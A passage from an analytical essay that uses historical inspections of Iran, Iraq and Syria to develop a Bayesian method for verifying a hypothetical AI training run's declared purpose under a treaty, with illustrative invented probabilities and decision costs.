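The evidence against this account surfaced in 2018, when Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran. Iran denies that it ever had a nuclear weapons programme and has called the archive a fabrication. Israeli officials decided which papers to show to journalists and to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington headed by David Albright, so readers of the papers depend on a selection made by Iran's main adversary. The IAEA had a similar problem in 2008, when it depended on a selection made by Iran.

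Albright, Heinonen and colleagues describe two of the papers in *Anatomy of Iran’s Deception and How Iran Benefited*. One is the title page of a presentation about the mill. The page names the defence ministry and the Amad Plan, which they say was Iran's secret weapons programme. The other paper records decisions by senior officials. According to this record, the mine's transfer to the Atomic Energy Organisation started on 18 March 2003, and the organisation would declare the mine to the IAEA as its own. The organisation had until 8 April 2004 to choose which company to present as its contractor, and Kimia Maadan was one of the options. If the record is genuine, Iran's claim of continuous civilian control was false.

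Olli Heinonen, who co-wrote the paper, ran the IAEA's safeguards department when it accepted Iran's explanation. According to the paper, his staff had privately judged that Gchine was probably part of the weapons programme. He was in a position to know this, but he also has a reason to want readers to believe it.

### The altered company record

Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Gchine Coverup*, examined a third paper, the official notice that a company called Kimia Maadan Natanz had dissolved. Somebody had written new dates above the typed ones in blue ink:

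| Event | Typed date | Handwritten date |
|---|---|---|
| The company's decision to dissolve | 22 December 2001 | 22 May 2003 |
| The registry's announcement | 7 February 2002 | 8 June 2003 |

The last date is the one Iran gave the IAEA. If the typed dates are right, the company no longer existed during the final year and a half of the work that Iran said the company had done.

Albright and Burkhard tested the two sets of dates with a detail that the writer had left alone, the announcement number, 32/40479. They searched an online database of Iranian legal notices for other companies' announcements from the same days:

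| Date | Numbers of other companies' announcements |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2002 | 32/40456, 32/40478, 32/40496 |
| 8 June 2003 | 32/9117, 32/9148 |

The number on the altered record follows directly after one issued on 7 February 2002, and is more than 31,000 higher than those from 8 June 2003. Albright and Burkhard suggest that the numbering restarts each Iranian year, which begins in March. A simple calculation supports them. The February date was the 324th day of its year and the June date the 80th, so the registry would have issued

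40,479 ÷ 324 ≈ 125 announcements a day in the first case

9,117 ÷ 80 ≈ 114 announcements a day in the second

The two rates are close enough that the numbering plausibly restarted each year. If it did, an announcement in early June could not have had a number above 40,000.

The number is good evidence that the typed date is the original one, but it does not establish who wrote the other dates, when or why. Somebody might have been correcting a mistake, but that is unlikely because the same hand also changed some of the dates for two unrelated companies whose notices appeared beside this one. Those changes would not be needed to correct one company's record, but they might be needed to make a copy of the page convincing.

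Albright and Burkhard write that Iran "apparently" falsified the record and that Kimia Maadan Natanz is "likely" the company in Iran's declaration. They have not seen the copy that Iran gave the IAEA. Two details give the identification some support. An Iranian registry website lists the company's registration date as 2 May 2000, two days before the date in Iran's account, and the person winding up the company had the same surname as the man whom the IAEA knew as head of Kimia Maadan.

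One of their arguments is weaker. They could not find the company's notice in the database, and they argue that a notice from June 2003 should be there because the database officially starts in March 2003. But the database also returned other companies' notices from February 2002, so their own theory doesn't explain the absence any better.

Although the test makes a careless forgery very unlikely, it would also not expose a careful forgery of the whole page by Iran's adversaries, who could have consulted the same database and read the June 2003 date in the IAEA's published report. More papers came out in 2022, when Israel's prime minister released a set that The Wall Street Journal had obtained. *Gchine Coverup Part 3* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) says these papers show that in about September 2004 a general warned the head of the Amad Plan to expect questions about Gchine and ordered him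 to prepare a "comprehensive scheme". By then the two analysts had dropped the word "apparently" and described the company record as falsified.

### What inspectors could have noticed without the archive

Some of the evidence against Gchine's civilian purpose was available much earlier. Iran had publicised its other uranium mine, Saghand, since the mid-1990s, although Saghand was years from opening. It left Gchine out of the international survey of uranium mines until after 2004, even though the mill there was nearly complete by August 2002. Iran's basic safeguards agreement did not require it to declare either mine, but it is odd that a civilian agency would publicise only the mine that was further from opening.

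Albright and Heinonen also argue from quantity. Gchine was to produce 21 tonnes of uranium a year, and one reload of fuel for the power reactor at Bushehr takes about 250 tonnes, or roughly twelve years of output. The same 21 tonnes would be enough for one or two weapons a year. This resembles the test in the whaling case, but it does not distinguish well between a civilian and a military purpose. By their own figures, Gchine and Saghand together could not have met half of the reactor's annual needs, yet Albright and Heinonen accept that Saghand was civilian. A government may open a small mine to gain experience or because the deposit is small.

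In 2015 the IAEA partly changed its view, reporting that information from before November 2011 had indicated that Gchine was a "potential source" of uranium for undeclared activities between 2000 and 2003. It did not withdraw its 2008 conclusion about the documents.

### Dividing a programme into "overt" and "covert" parts

The archive also contains papers about what Iran planned to do with its weapons researchers. In *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, Albright, Heinonen and Stricker describe eight meetings in August and September 2003 of a committee for Project 110, the part of the Amad Plan that dealt with warheads. The IAEA was pressing Iran about its hidden enrichment work at the time, and American troops had recently taken Baghdad.

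According to the minutes, the committee sorted its work by whether it had a believable civilian or defensive explanation. One participant defined overt activities as those that "could be explained as part of something else". Another said that neutron research had to stay secret because they had no explanation for it. A defence official insisted that neither the overt nor the secret part would lose staff. A separate planning document proposed that the overt part consist of two university centres, one for applied physics and one for research on shock waves and explosions. Each would formally belong to its university or institute, but the project's leadership would have a say in appointing the supervisor.

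The minutes are less reliable than the planning document. Albright and colleagues checked Israel's translation of the planning document against the Farsi, but they had only Israel's translation of the minutes because Israel did not supply the original. The quotations from the minutes are therefore excerpts that Israel's government chose and translated, and nobody outside it can check what the speakers said before or after them.

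Even if both are authentic, they record a plan and do not show what the university centres later did. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. The IAEA reported in 2015 that some work had continued after that, but that it had found no sign of any after 2009. Albright and colleagues read the archive as evidence that the programme carried on in a smaller, dispersed form. The plan supports their reading of what Iran intended more than it shows how much work anyone did.

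Like the junior scientists at Biopreparat, a physicist at such a centre could have published honest papers on shock waves without knowing about the plan. The only visible sign would have been who chose the director. Purchase records can reveal a similar connection. Albright and Heinonen's paper on Gchine describes enquiries from the early 1990s that were sent in Sharif University's name but gave suppliers a reply fax number at the military-linked Physics Research Centre. An inspector at the protein institute should find out who appointed the project's head, who could dismiss them, and where suppliers send their replies.

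### Syria's declarations

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other states then destroyed, along with 27 production facilities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified that destruction but never accepted the declaration as accurate and complete. From 2014 they raised 26 problems with the declaration, and Syria's government had resolved only a few of them when it fell in December 2024.

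Syria's new authorities have let inspectors visit more places and speak to people who worked in the programme. By November 2025 the inspectors had been to 19 sites, only four of which the old government had declared, according to a summary in Alma Center's *Syria’s Unresolved Chemical Weapons Threat*. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), published in May, Syria had declared 26 locations, and more than 100 others may have been involved. Samples, interviews and documents indicate that at least four of the sites visited may be sites Syria should have declared. Inspectors had also just found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in northern and central Syria. The rockets include the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta*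 (2026).

The munitions are the strongest part of this evidence because inspectors can tell that a chemical bomb was missing from a declaration without interpreting any files. The papers will take longer to assess. The authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes in January 2026 and another three, with more than 7,500 pages, in March. In May the inspectors found thousands more pages themselves, but they had not yet reported what the documents showed. By October the total had reached about 100,000 documents, according to Jeles (2026) in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, an article for Syria's state news agency. The new government has a reason to make its predecessor look bad, so inspectors will need to check the papers against the sites and samples.

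OPCW head Fernando Arias said that Syria's former government had "withheld information" and tried without success to mislead his staff, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. So far the findings concern omissions more than false civilian purposes, but they vindicate the inspectors' refusal, for more than ten years, to call the declaration complete even though they could not prove what was missing.

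A full account may never be possible. Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reported that Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said he did not believe the country could produce a "100-percent accurate" declaration, which he blamed partly on Israeli air strikes. Inspectors also had to leave Syria in March 2026 because of the regional war, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them.

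### Why staging works

Most of the documents supporting a false purpose can be accurate. Al Hakam's feeding trials were real, since the plant made feed and a university tested it on chickens. If Albright and Burkhard are right about Gchine, the workers, ore and building costs were also real, and only the name of the responsible ministry and some dates on a company record were false, so an inspector sampling that file at random would mostly have seen accurate documents.

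The declarant also controls the archive. Iraq emptied its files before the first biological inspectors arrived, and nobody outside Syria could read that country's papers until the government fell. A declarant who learns what the inspectors are worried about can also look for papers that answer those worries, or write them. This greatly weakens the kind of agreement that the IAEA relied on in 2008. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of honest files agree with everything the inspectors already know. If the author of a false file has to guess what they know, perhaps 30 per cent of false files would agree as well, and the likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is

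0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3

If the person writing a false file knows what the inspectors know, 90 per cent of false files would also agree with the inspectors' information, and the ratio falls to 1. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA records and used them to prepare its answers. If so, the agreement between Iran's documents and the Agency's information was very weak evidence that the documents were true. This is another reason to fix the set of records before asking about any of them.

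An inspector who reads everything on offer still sees only part of the project's history. UNMOVIC thought that Iraq may have meant Al Hakam to make civilian goods whenever it had no urgent need of weapons. An inspector who visited such a plant during civilian production would correctly report that it was making chicken feed. The vaccine plant at Al Dawrah was a genuine civilian facility before the weapons programme arrived. Operators can switch a cluster of 512 chips to a new purpose faster than they could convert either plant, because they have no tanks to clean first.

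Inspectors also need more evidence to accuse a state than to accept its explanation. Albright and Heinonen blame the IAEA's hesitation over Gchine on Iran's firm denials, on member states that grew tired of the dispute, and on senior officials who discounted the evidence. Their criticism has some force, but they made it knowing what the archive contained, which the inspectors did not know at the time. In 2003, many governments treated similar suspicions about Iraq as proof, and the weapons were not there. The OPCW avoided both errors in Syria by leaving questions open for years without accepting the declaration or accusing anyone.

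The evidence that undermined these accounts mostly came from people who had kept it for their own reasons:

| Evidence | Who held it | Equivalent for the protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of growth medium | Foreign suppliers | Sales of English text, or wages for people who rate a chatbot's answers |
| Numbers on other companies' notices | Iran's public database of legal notices | Numbers on a funder's other grants or a supplier's other invoices |
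| A fax number on purchase enquiries | Foreign suppliers | The contact address on a chip order |
| Papers and munitions from the old programme | Syria's new government | Files that open after a change of management or government |

The first row is the most useful for finding an undeclared second use. Growth medium was damaging evidence because making the declared products did not require it. Similarly, a protein model is not trained on English prose, so an invoice for a large amount of it would need an explanation, however good the biology was. The second row is easy to check. If a foundation numbers its grants in order, an inspector can ask for the dates of the awards just before and after the institute's. A forger who altered the institute's record would have trouble altering those of other recipients too.

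These cases are known because the false accounts were exposed, so nobody can calculate from them how often staging succeeds, but they do give an idea of how long exposure can take. About four years passed between Iraq's declaration of Al Hakam and its admission, fourteen between the declaration of Gchine and the seizure of the archive, and eleven between Syria's declaration and the fall of its government. The protein institute's run would last 28 days, and most businesses do not keep routine invoices for fourteen years. The treaty should therefore require sellers of chips and data to keep records of what they supply to exempt projects, and the verification body should take its own copies when it approves a run.

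## Weighing the file and stating a finding

After reading the records and questioning the staff, an inspector has to give governments an answer they can act on. Most of what the institute supplied will agree with its declaration, so the inspector can easily mistake a large amount of material for strong evidence. To avoid this, the inspector should consider how often a false file would also contain each item.

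### The value of one document

Suppose the institute has a complete research plan. With invented figures, an inspector would find such a plan in 95 per cent of honest projects and 90 per cent of staged ones, since anyone staging a project knows that inspectors will ask for the plan first. The likelihood ratio is

0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

The inspector then multiplies the odds held before seeing the plan by this ratio:

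odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If honest science seemed 17 times as probable as staging before the plan turned up, it now seems about 18 times as probable. Ten unrelated documents, each as informative as the plan, would together multiply the odds of honesty by only 1.7. A missing plan would be more informative. It would halve those odds, because 10 per cent of staged projects lack a plan, compared with 5 per cent of honest ones.

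Nobody has counted staged AI projects, so real inspectors would have to estimate these percentages. They should give rough ranges, because two decimal places would imply precision they don't have. They should also write down their estimates before opening the file. Otherwise they may decide how much a document matters after seeing which side it favours.

### Several documents from one source

Inspectors can multiply ratios only if the items of evidence are independent. Suppose the plan, the notebooks and the staff's testimony would each convince an inspector in 90 per cent of honest projects and 30 per cent of staged ones. Each then has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, and multiplying the three gives 27. But in a staged project the same manager may have written the plan, ordered notebooks to match it and rehearsed the staff. If that manager is good enough to produce a convincing plan, the notebooks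 will probably be convincing too, perhaps in 90 per cent of cases. The second ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and so is the third. The combined ratio is therefore 3, and a figure of 27 overstates the evidence ninefold.

American intelligence agencies made this mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, by a panel the US president appointed to explain why the agencies had been wrong, describes how frequent reports on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source. Almost all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. A second informant seemed to corroborate him. The agency handling that man decided in May 2002 that he was a fabricator and issued a warning, but did not withdraw his reports, and analysts used them again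 that October.

The CIA found no connection between Curveball and the exile group behind the second informant, so two independent sources can both be false. It suspected that Curveball had lied to gain permanent asylum. The draft AI agreement offers asylum to whistleblowers, so some of them may have the same motive. Evidence outside Curveball's control exposed him. Travel records showed he had been abroad when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident, and satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took.

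Outside corroboration counts for more than another internal document because a declarant cannot easily arrange it, so it is unlikely to exist if the declared purpose is false. Inspectors should also record which conclusions depend on which sources. The WMD Commission found that US intelligence agencies had no electronic system for tracing this, which made it hard to correct earlier reports after a source was discredited.

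### The protein institute's file

Suppose the inspector starts with a probability of 0.85 for science only, 0.05 for a staged purpose and 0.10 for real science with an undeclared second use. These figures and those in the next table are invented. The file contains three useful items:

| Evidence | Chance if the science is real | Chance if it is staged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete research plan | 95 per cent | 90 per cent | 1.06 |
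| Notebooks and staff accounts that fit the plan | 78 per cent | 60 per cent | 1.3 |
| A foreign laboratory's own records of testing predictions from the pilot runs | 95 per cent | 5 per cent | 19 |

The percentages in the second row already take the plan's existence into account, so the inspector can multiply the ratios. Together they make the file about 26 times more likely if the science is real than if it is not, and nearly all of that comes from the foreign laboratory evidence.

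The science is real in two of the three accounts, so the inspector multiplies both by 26 and then divides each result by the total, 24.75:

| Account | Before | Multiplied by | Result | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science only | 0.85 | 26 | 22.1 | 0.89 |
| Staged purpose | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Real science with a second use | 0.10 | 26 | 2.6 | 0.105 |

The file has nearly ruled out staging, but it doesn't help distinguish science only from a second use. Science only is still 8.5 times as probable as a second use, as it was at the start. The probability of a second use has risen slightly, because the probability that staging lost is now split between the two remaining accounts. Perfect proof that the biology is real would raise it to at most 0.1053.

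The two governments that must approve the run may also start with different suspicions. If a rival starts with probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 for the three accounts, it should end with about 0.66, 0.004 and 0.33 after weighing the same file. Both governments now agree that the biology is real, but they disagree about the second use as much as before. Inspectors should therefore report how strongly the evidence separates each pair of accounts and let each government apply that result to its own starting probabilities.

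### Looking for the second use

To decide between the two remaining accounts, the inspector needs evidence that the biology does not explain, such as surplus training engineers, unaccounted-for chip time, purchases of English text, revealing instructions to AI agents, or unexpected recipients of the performance measurements.

Suppose the inspector's search for all of these would find something in 60 per cent of projects with a second use or a staged purpose and, through a misunderstanding, in 5 per cent of honest projects. These figures are invented.

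| | Science only | Staged purpose | Second use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.105 |
| If it finds nothing | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| If it finds something | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

If a search finds nothing, the probability of a second use falls by roughly half. It doesn't fall further because the search would miss four in ten cases of second use. If the search finds something, the probability rises to 58 per cent, which justifies demanding an explanation but is far too low to support an accusation.

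The search would find nothing about 89 per cent of the time and something about 11 per cent of the time. The average of the two later probabilities of a second use, weighted by these chances, must equal the original 0.105. So if finding something would increase the inspector's suspicion, finding nothing has to reduce it.

### Missing records in Iraq

Some American analysts reached that point over Iraq. In June 1991, after international inspectors photographed nuclear equipment that Iraq had withheld, Iraq decided to destroy some of its forbidden items in secret. According to the Iraq Inquiry, it did so in a way meant to keep anyone from establishing what it had destroyed and how much. It admitted the destruction only in March 1992. In a 1997 letter quoted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq called the destruction "entirely unrecorded" and said it had not foreseen having to prove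 it to anybody.

Inspectors had good reasons to doubt Iraq's claims. UNSCOM reported in 1999 that documents Iraq said no longer existed were often found by inspectors or later produced by Iraq. Iraq also said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and that the agent would have decayed long ago. But when inspectors sampled a dozen mustard shells from a former storage site, the agent was still 94 to 97 per cent pure. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM's biological team also thought Iraqi officials "tended to change production data to accommodate newly discovered facts".

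During the 1990s, US agencies concluded that Iraq still had chemical munitions, mainly because its declarations did not match what inspectors had found. In October 2002 they estimated that Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents and possibly 500. Analysts based the higher estimate more on images of suspected sites than on missing records, but the earlier belief influenced how they interpreted the images. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq's weapons capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991", although Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended.

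The inference from missing records to hidden weapons went wrong because it left out the possibility that the state had destroyed its weapons secretly. Suppose, with invented figures, that records would be missing in 90 per cent of cases where a state had hidden its weapons and 10 per cent of cases where it had destroyed them in an orderly way. Missing records would then be nine times as likely if the weapons were hidden as if they were destroyed in an orderly way. But a state that destroyed its weapons secretly, to conceal that it had ever kept them, would also lack records about 90 per cent of the time, so missing records would not help distinguish hidden weapons from secretly destroyed ones.

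An AI institute could leave the same kind of gap. If logs from last spring are missing, the institute may have deleted them to hide an unreported run that it has since abandoned. That would be a violation, but it would not show that the present run has a second use. The inspector should list such explanations before deciding what a gap means.

The agencies also discounted evidence in Iraq's favour. Most of the agencies thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. The tubes matched those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996 in both dimensions and material, but analysts called the rocket explanation a cover story. They took a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was important, although an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise version. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had made their theory almost impossible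 to disprove.

Attempts to comply could look like concealment too. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, publicly cited an intercepted order to remove references to nerve agents as proof that Iraq was obstructing inspectors. A later Pentagon report, described in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, judged this interpretation wrong. A 2006 CIA review, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), blamed analysts for failing to consider how events looked to the Iraqi government.

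Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, avoided the error at the time. In *Briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003), he described a document suggesting that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned against concluding that the agent existed, but did not rule it out. He also welcomed Iraq's new list of 83 people who had taken part in the chemical destruction. After the invasion, according to *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (UN News, 2003), he warned that missing records did not prove that weapons existed, but that without an accounting nobody could be confident that the programmes had ended.

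### Documents from the accuser

In the Niger case, the false papers supported the accusation. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One included the purported exact text of an agreement for 500 tons. It also mentioned a trip to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, which matched separate reports from 1999. The match was weak evidence of the sale, because a forger can build a false contract around a real trip.

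An Italian journalist gave the documents themselves to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. The State Department's analysts soon expressed serious doubts. For months, though, the CIA didn't examine the papers properly or mention those doubts when officials asked about the deal.

The IAEA received copies of the papers in February 2003 and compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government, as VOA reported. The papers had false signatures, misspelt words and wrong official titles, and cited an outdated law. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The IAEA told the Security Council on 7 March that the papers were not authentic. Four days later, the CIA's *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) did not dispute this. In April the CIA withdrew all three original reports because they relied on the same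 forgeries.

The forgery did not prove Iraq innocent. In its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the IAEA called the specific allegation unfounded but noted that Iraq might still have tried to import uranium at some other time. When a document turns out to be false, the inspector should normally disregard it and everything that depends on it, and return to the odds from before it was considered. But if the declarant forged the document, the forgery is evidence about the declarant.

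In 2008 Raw Story published an article by Gareth Porter about documents that American intelligence had obtained on alleged Iranian weapons studies. One was a letter from 2003 with handwritten notes about a missile, and Iran gave the IAEA a copy of the same letter without the notes. Porter's anonymous sources said that some IAEA officials suspected fabrication, while others thought that several copies had circulated among the staff. The clean copy is weak evidence of forgery, because it would exist whether a forger or an Iranian engineer had written the notes on another copy. Porter also relied on Iran's papers about the company behind the Gchine mine, but later evidence cast doubt on its civilian status, so those papers are a poor standard for testing other documents.

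The protein institute also needs protection from this kind of accusation. Suppose a rival government gives inspectors a code file as evidence that the engineers were training a language model. The inspectors should ask for the original and check it against the signed ledger of code changes. If the ledger is complete and contains no matching entry, the file probably did not come from the institute's declared work.

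The rival government may refuse to explain how it obtained the file. Blix believed inspectors should report only evidence they can examine themselves and present publicly, but he used secret tips to decide where to look. One tip led his team to a private home containing documents on laser enrichment, and others led to sites with nothing forbidden.

### What the IAEA's phrases mean

The inspector must then describe the result in words that governments will not misread. In its 2008 report on Iran, GOV/2008/4, the IAEA used graded phrases instead of declaring each explanation true or false.

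| Phrase | What the IAEA commits itself to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with" | The explanation agrees with information that the inspectors already have | Whether a false explanation would agree just as well |
| "Not inconsistent with" | The inspectors have found nothing that contradicts the explanation | Whether they knew enough to find a contradiction |
| "No longer outstanding at this stage" | The IAEA has stopped treating the question as unresolved | Whether new evidence will reopen it |

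Calling evidence "consistent with" an explanation means that the evidence is reasonably probable if the explanation is true. This is only half of a likelihood ratio, because it omits how probable the evidence is if the explanation is false. The IAEA used the phrase for the polonium experiments, where it had the reactor logbook, and also for Gchine, where it relied heavily on Iran's own documents. A reader could not tell from the wording that one conclusion had much better support.

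Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told its governing board that closing its questions to Iran was a "technical judgment". He added in his *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* that the agency was still seeking corroboration and checking whether Iran's declarations were complete. This was sensible because it let the IAEA acknowledge Iran's answers without promising never to ask again.

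Readers can easily lose these distinctions. When the Carnegie Endowment (2008) assessed Iran's progress, it grouped "consistent" and "not inconsistent" together and counted all but two issues as answered in one of these ways. ElBaradei said the IAEA had clarified all but one issue. Carnegie did point out that the open issues were the ones most closely connected with weapons.

A treaty body could make its findings clearer by separating what inspectors verified from what they accepted. UNSCOM did this in 1999 when it warned that its accounts of Iraq's weapons often started from totals that Iraq had declared and nobody had confirmed. The IAEA did the same for 32 tonnes of a high explosive that Iraq said it had moved for civilian use. Inspectors followed the paperwork, took samples at the declared sites and had no indication of any other use, but they added that no technical method could measure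 how much Iraq had used in the declared explosions.

For the protein institute, a finding in this style would report that a foreign laboratory had confirmed testing the pilot predictions, and that inspectors judged the biology to be real. It would state that the institute's own error measurements justified the size of the run, but that inspectors had not repeated them. It would also report that inspectors had searched for the second use and found no sign of it, but that the search could well have missed it. Governments could then see that the two conclusions are not equally secure.

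### Who must prove what

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had forbidden weapons or declare the country disarmed. UNSCOM refused because the Security Council had required Iraq to disclose everything and the inspectors to verify it. Reversing these duties would have made serious errors likely, since Iraq controlled the most important information.

The WMD Commission criticised American analysts for requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons. That criticism is compatible with requiring the inspected party to supply the evidence, because who must supply it is a separate question from what to believe when it is missing. A treaty can make the institute responsible for explaining its project and refuse approval if it does not. The refusal would show only that the institute failed to explain the project, so neither inspectors nor governments should later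 cite it as proof of a second use.

The burden should also be one the institute can meet. The institute can account for its staff, chips, data and measurements, but it cannot prove that no engineer has a secret plan. If a record is missing for a good reason, the institute should be allowed to offer a substitute, such as testimony from people who saw the work. Blix acknowledged that Iraq might find it hard to supply evidence in every case, but he still thought the task was Iraq's. He contrasted Iraq's conduct with that of South Africa, which cooperated fully with inspectors for two years and so gained the world's confidence that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons programme.

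Who bears the burden also depends on what happens when inspectors give no answer. The draft agreement requires written approval, so a run cannot go ahead while inspectors are undecided, whereas delay favours the declarant under the website variant's thirty-day rule. Written approval is safer for a large run under an exemption, but inspectors need a deadline to decide and give reasons. Otherwise a rival government could block foreign science by never finishing an inspection.

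If the inspectors want to report a violation, the burden of proof should shift to them. A temporary pause should require less proof than an accusation. A specific discrepancy could be enough, provided the institute has had a chance to explain it.

### Choosing what to do

A treaty body can approve the run, approve it with conditions, ask for more evidence or refuse. The choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. Wrongly refusing the run would deny chemists a useful model, and other laboratories may stop applying. If the body wrongly approves it, engineers may learn how to train a forbidden system, which can't be undone.

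Suppose that wrongly refusing an honest run costs 1 unit and wrongly approving a staged run or one with a second use costs 10. Conditions cost 0.1 in either case and halve the harm from a bad run. A further search costs 0.05 in delay and detects problems at the rates given earlier. With these invented figures and the probabilities from the institute's file, the average costs are:

| Decision | Cost if science only | Cost if staged or second use | Average cost |
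|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 10 | 1.07 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Approve with conditions | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.64 |
| Search first, then decide | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | 0.40 |

Searching first is the best option because the result would change the decision. The body should approve with conditions if the search finds nothing, and refuse if it finds something the institute cannot explain. More evidence about the biology would not change the decision, since it could hardly alter the probability of a second use.

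The answer depends heavily on how much harm governments expect from a bad run. If approving a bad run is 10 times as harmful as refusing a good one, refusal beats unconditional approval once the chance of a bad run exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. If it is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is about 1 per cent, and refusal has the lowest expected harm even after a clean search. Hardly any large project could then use the exemption. Governments should therefore debate these estimates when they draft the treaty, before either side has a particular laboratory to protect or obstruct. They could also reduce the harm by approving smaller runs.

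Conditions should address whichever explanation of the run the evidence has not ruled out. If that is a second use, it would help to have an outside company keep the agents' logs, limit the project to the two training specialists that the biologists need, and forbid the institute to pass performance measurements to its sponsor. A requirement to publish protein results would do little about a second use. The body could also approve the run in parts, releasing the next part only after inspectors have compared the job queue with the plan.

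Anyone requesting more evidence should state what question it would answer and how much time is needed. When the IAEA left Iraq in March 2003, it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. It estimated that, with continued cooperation, it could have given credible assurance within two to three months. It expected some uncertainty to remain even then, so it planned to continue monitoring.

Most declarations should not need this much work. Between May 2002 and March 2003 the IAEA reviewed 9,965 communications about contracts for exports to Iraq. It asked for more information in 366 cases, or 3.7 per cent, and found prohibited items in nine. Checking goods against a list is much easier than judging a project's purpose, so an AI treaty body would probably ask for further evidence more often. But it could likewise approve small, familiar projects quickly and fully investigate those whose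 staff, chips or spending exceed what the science requires.
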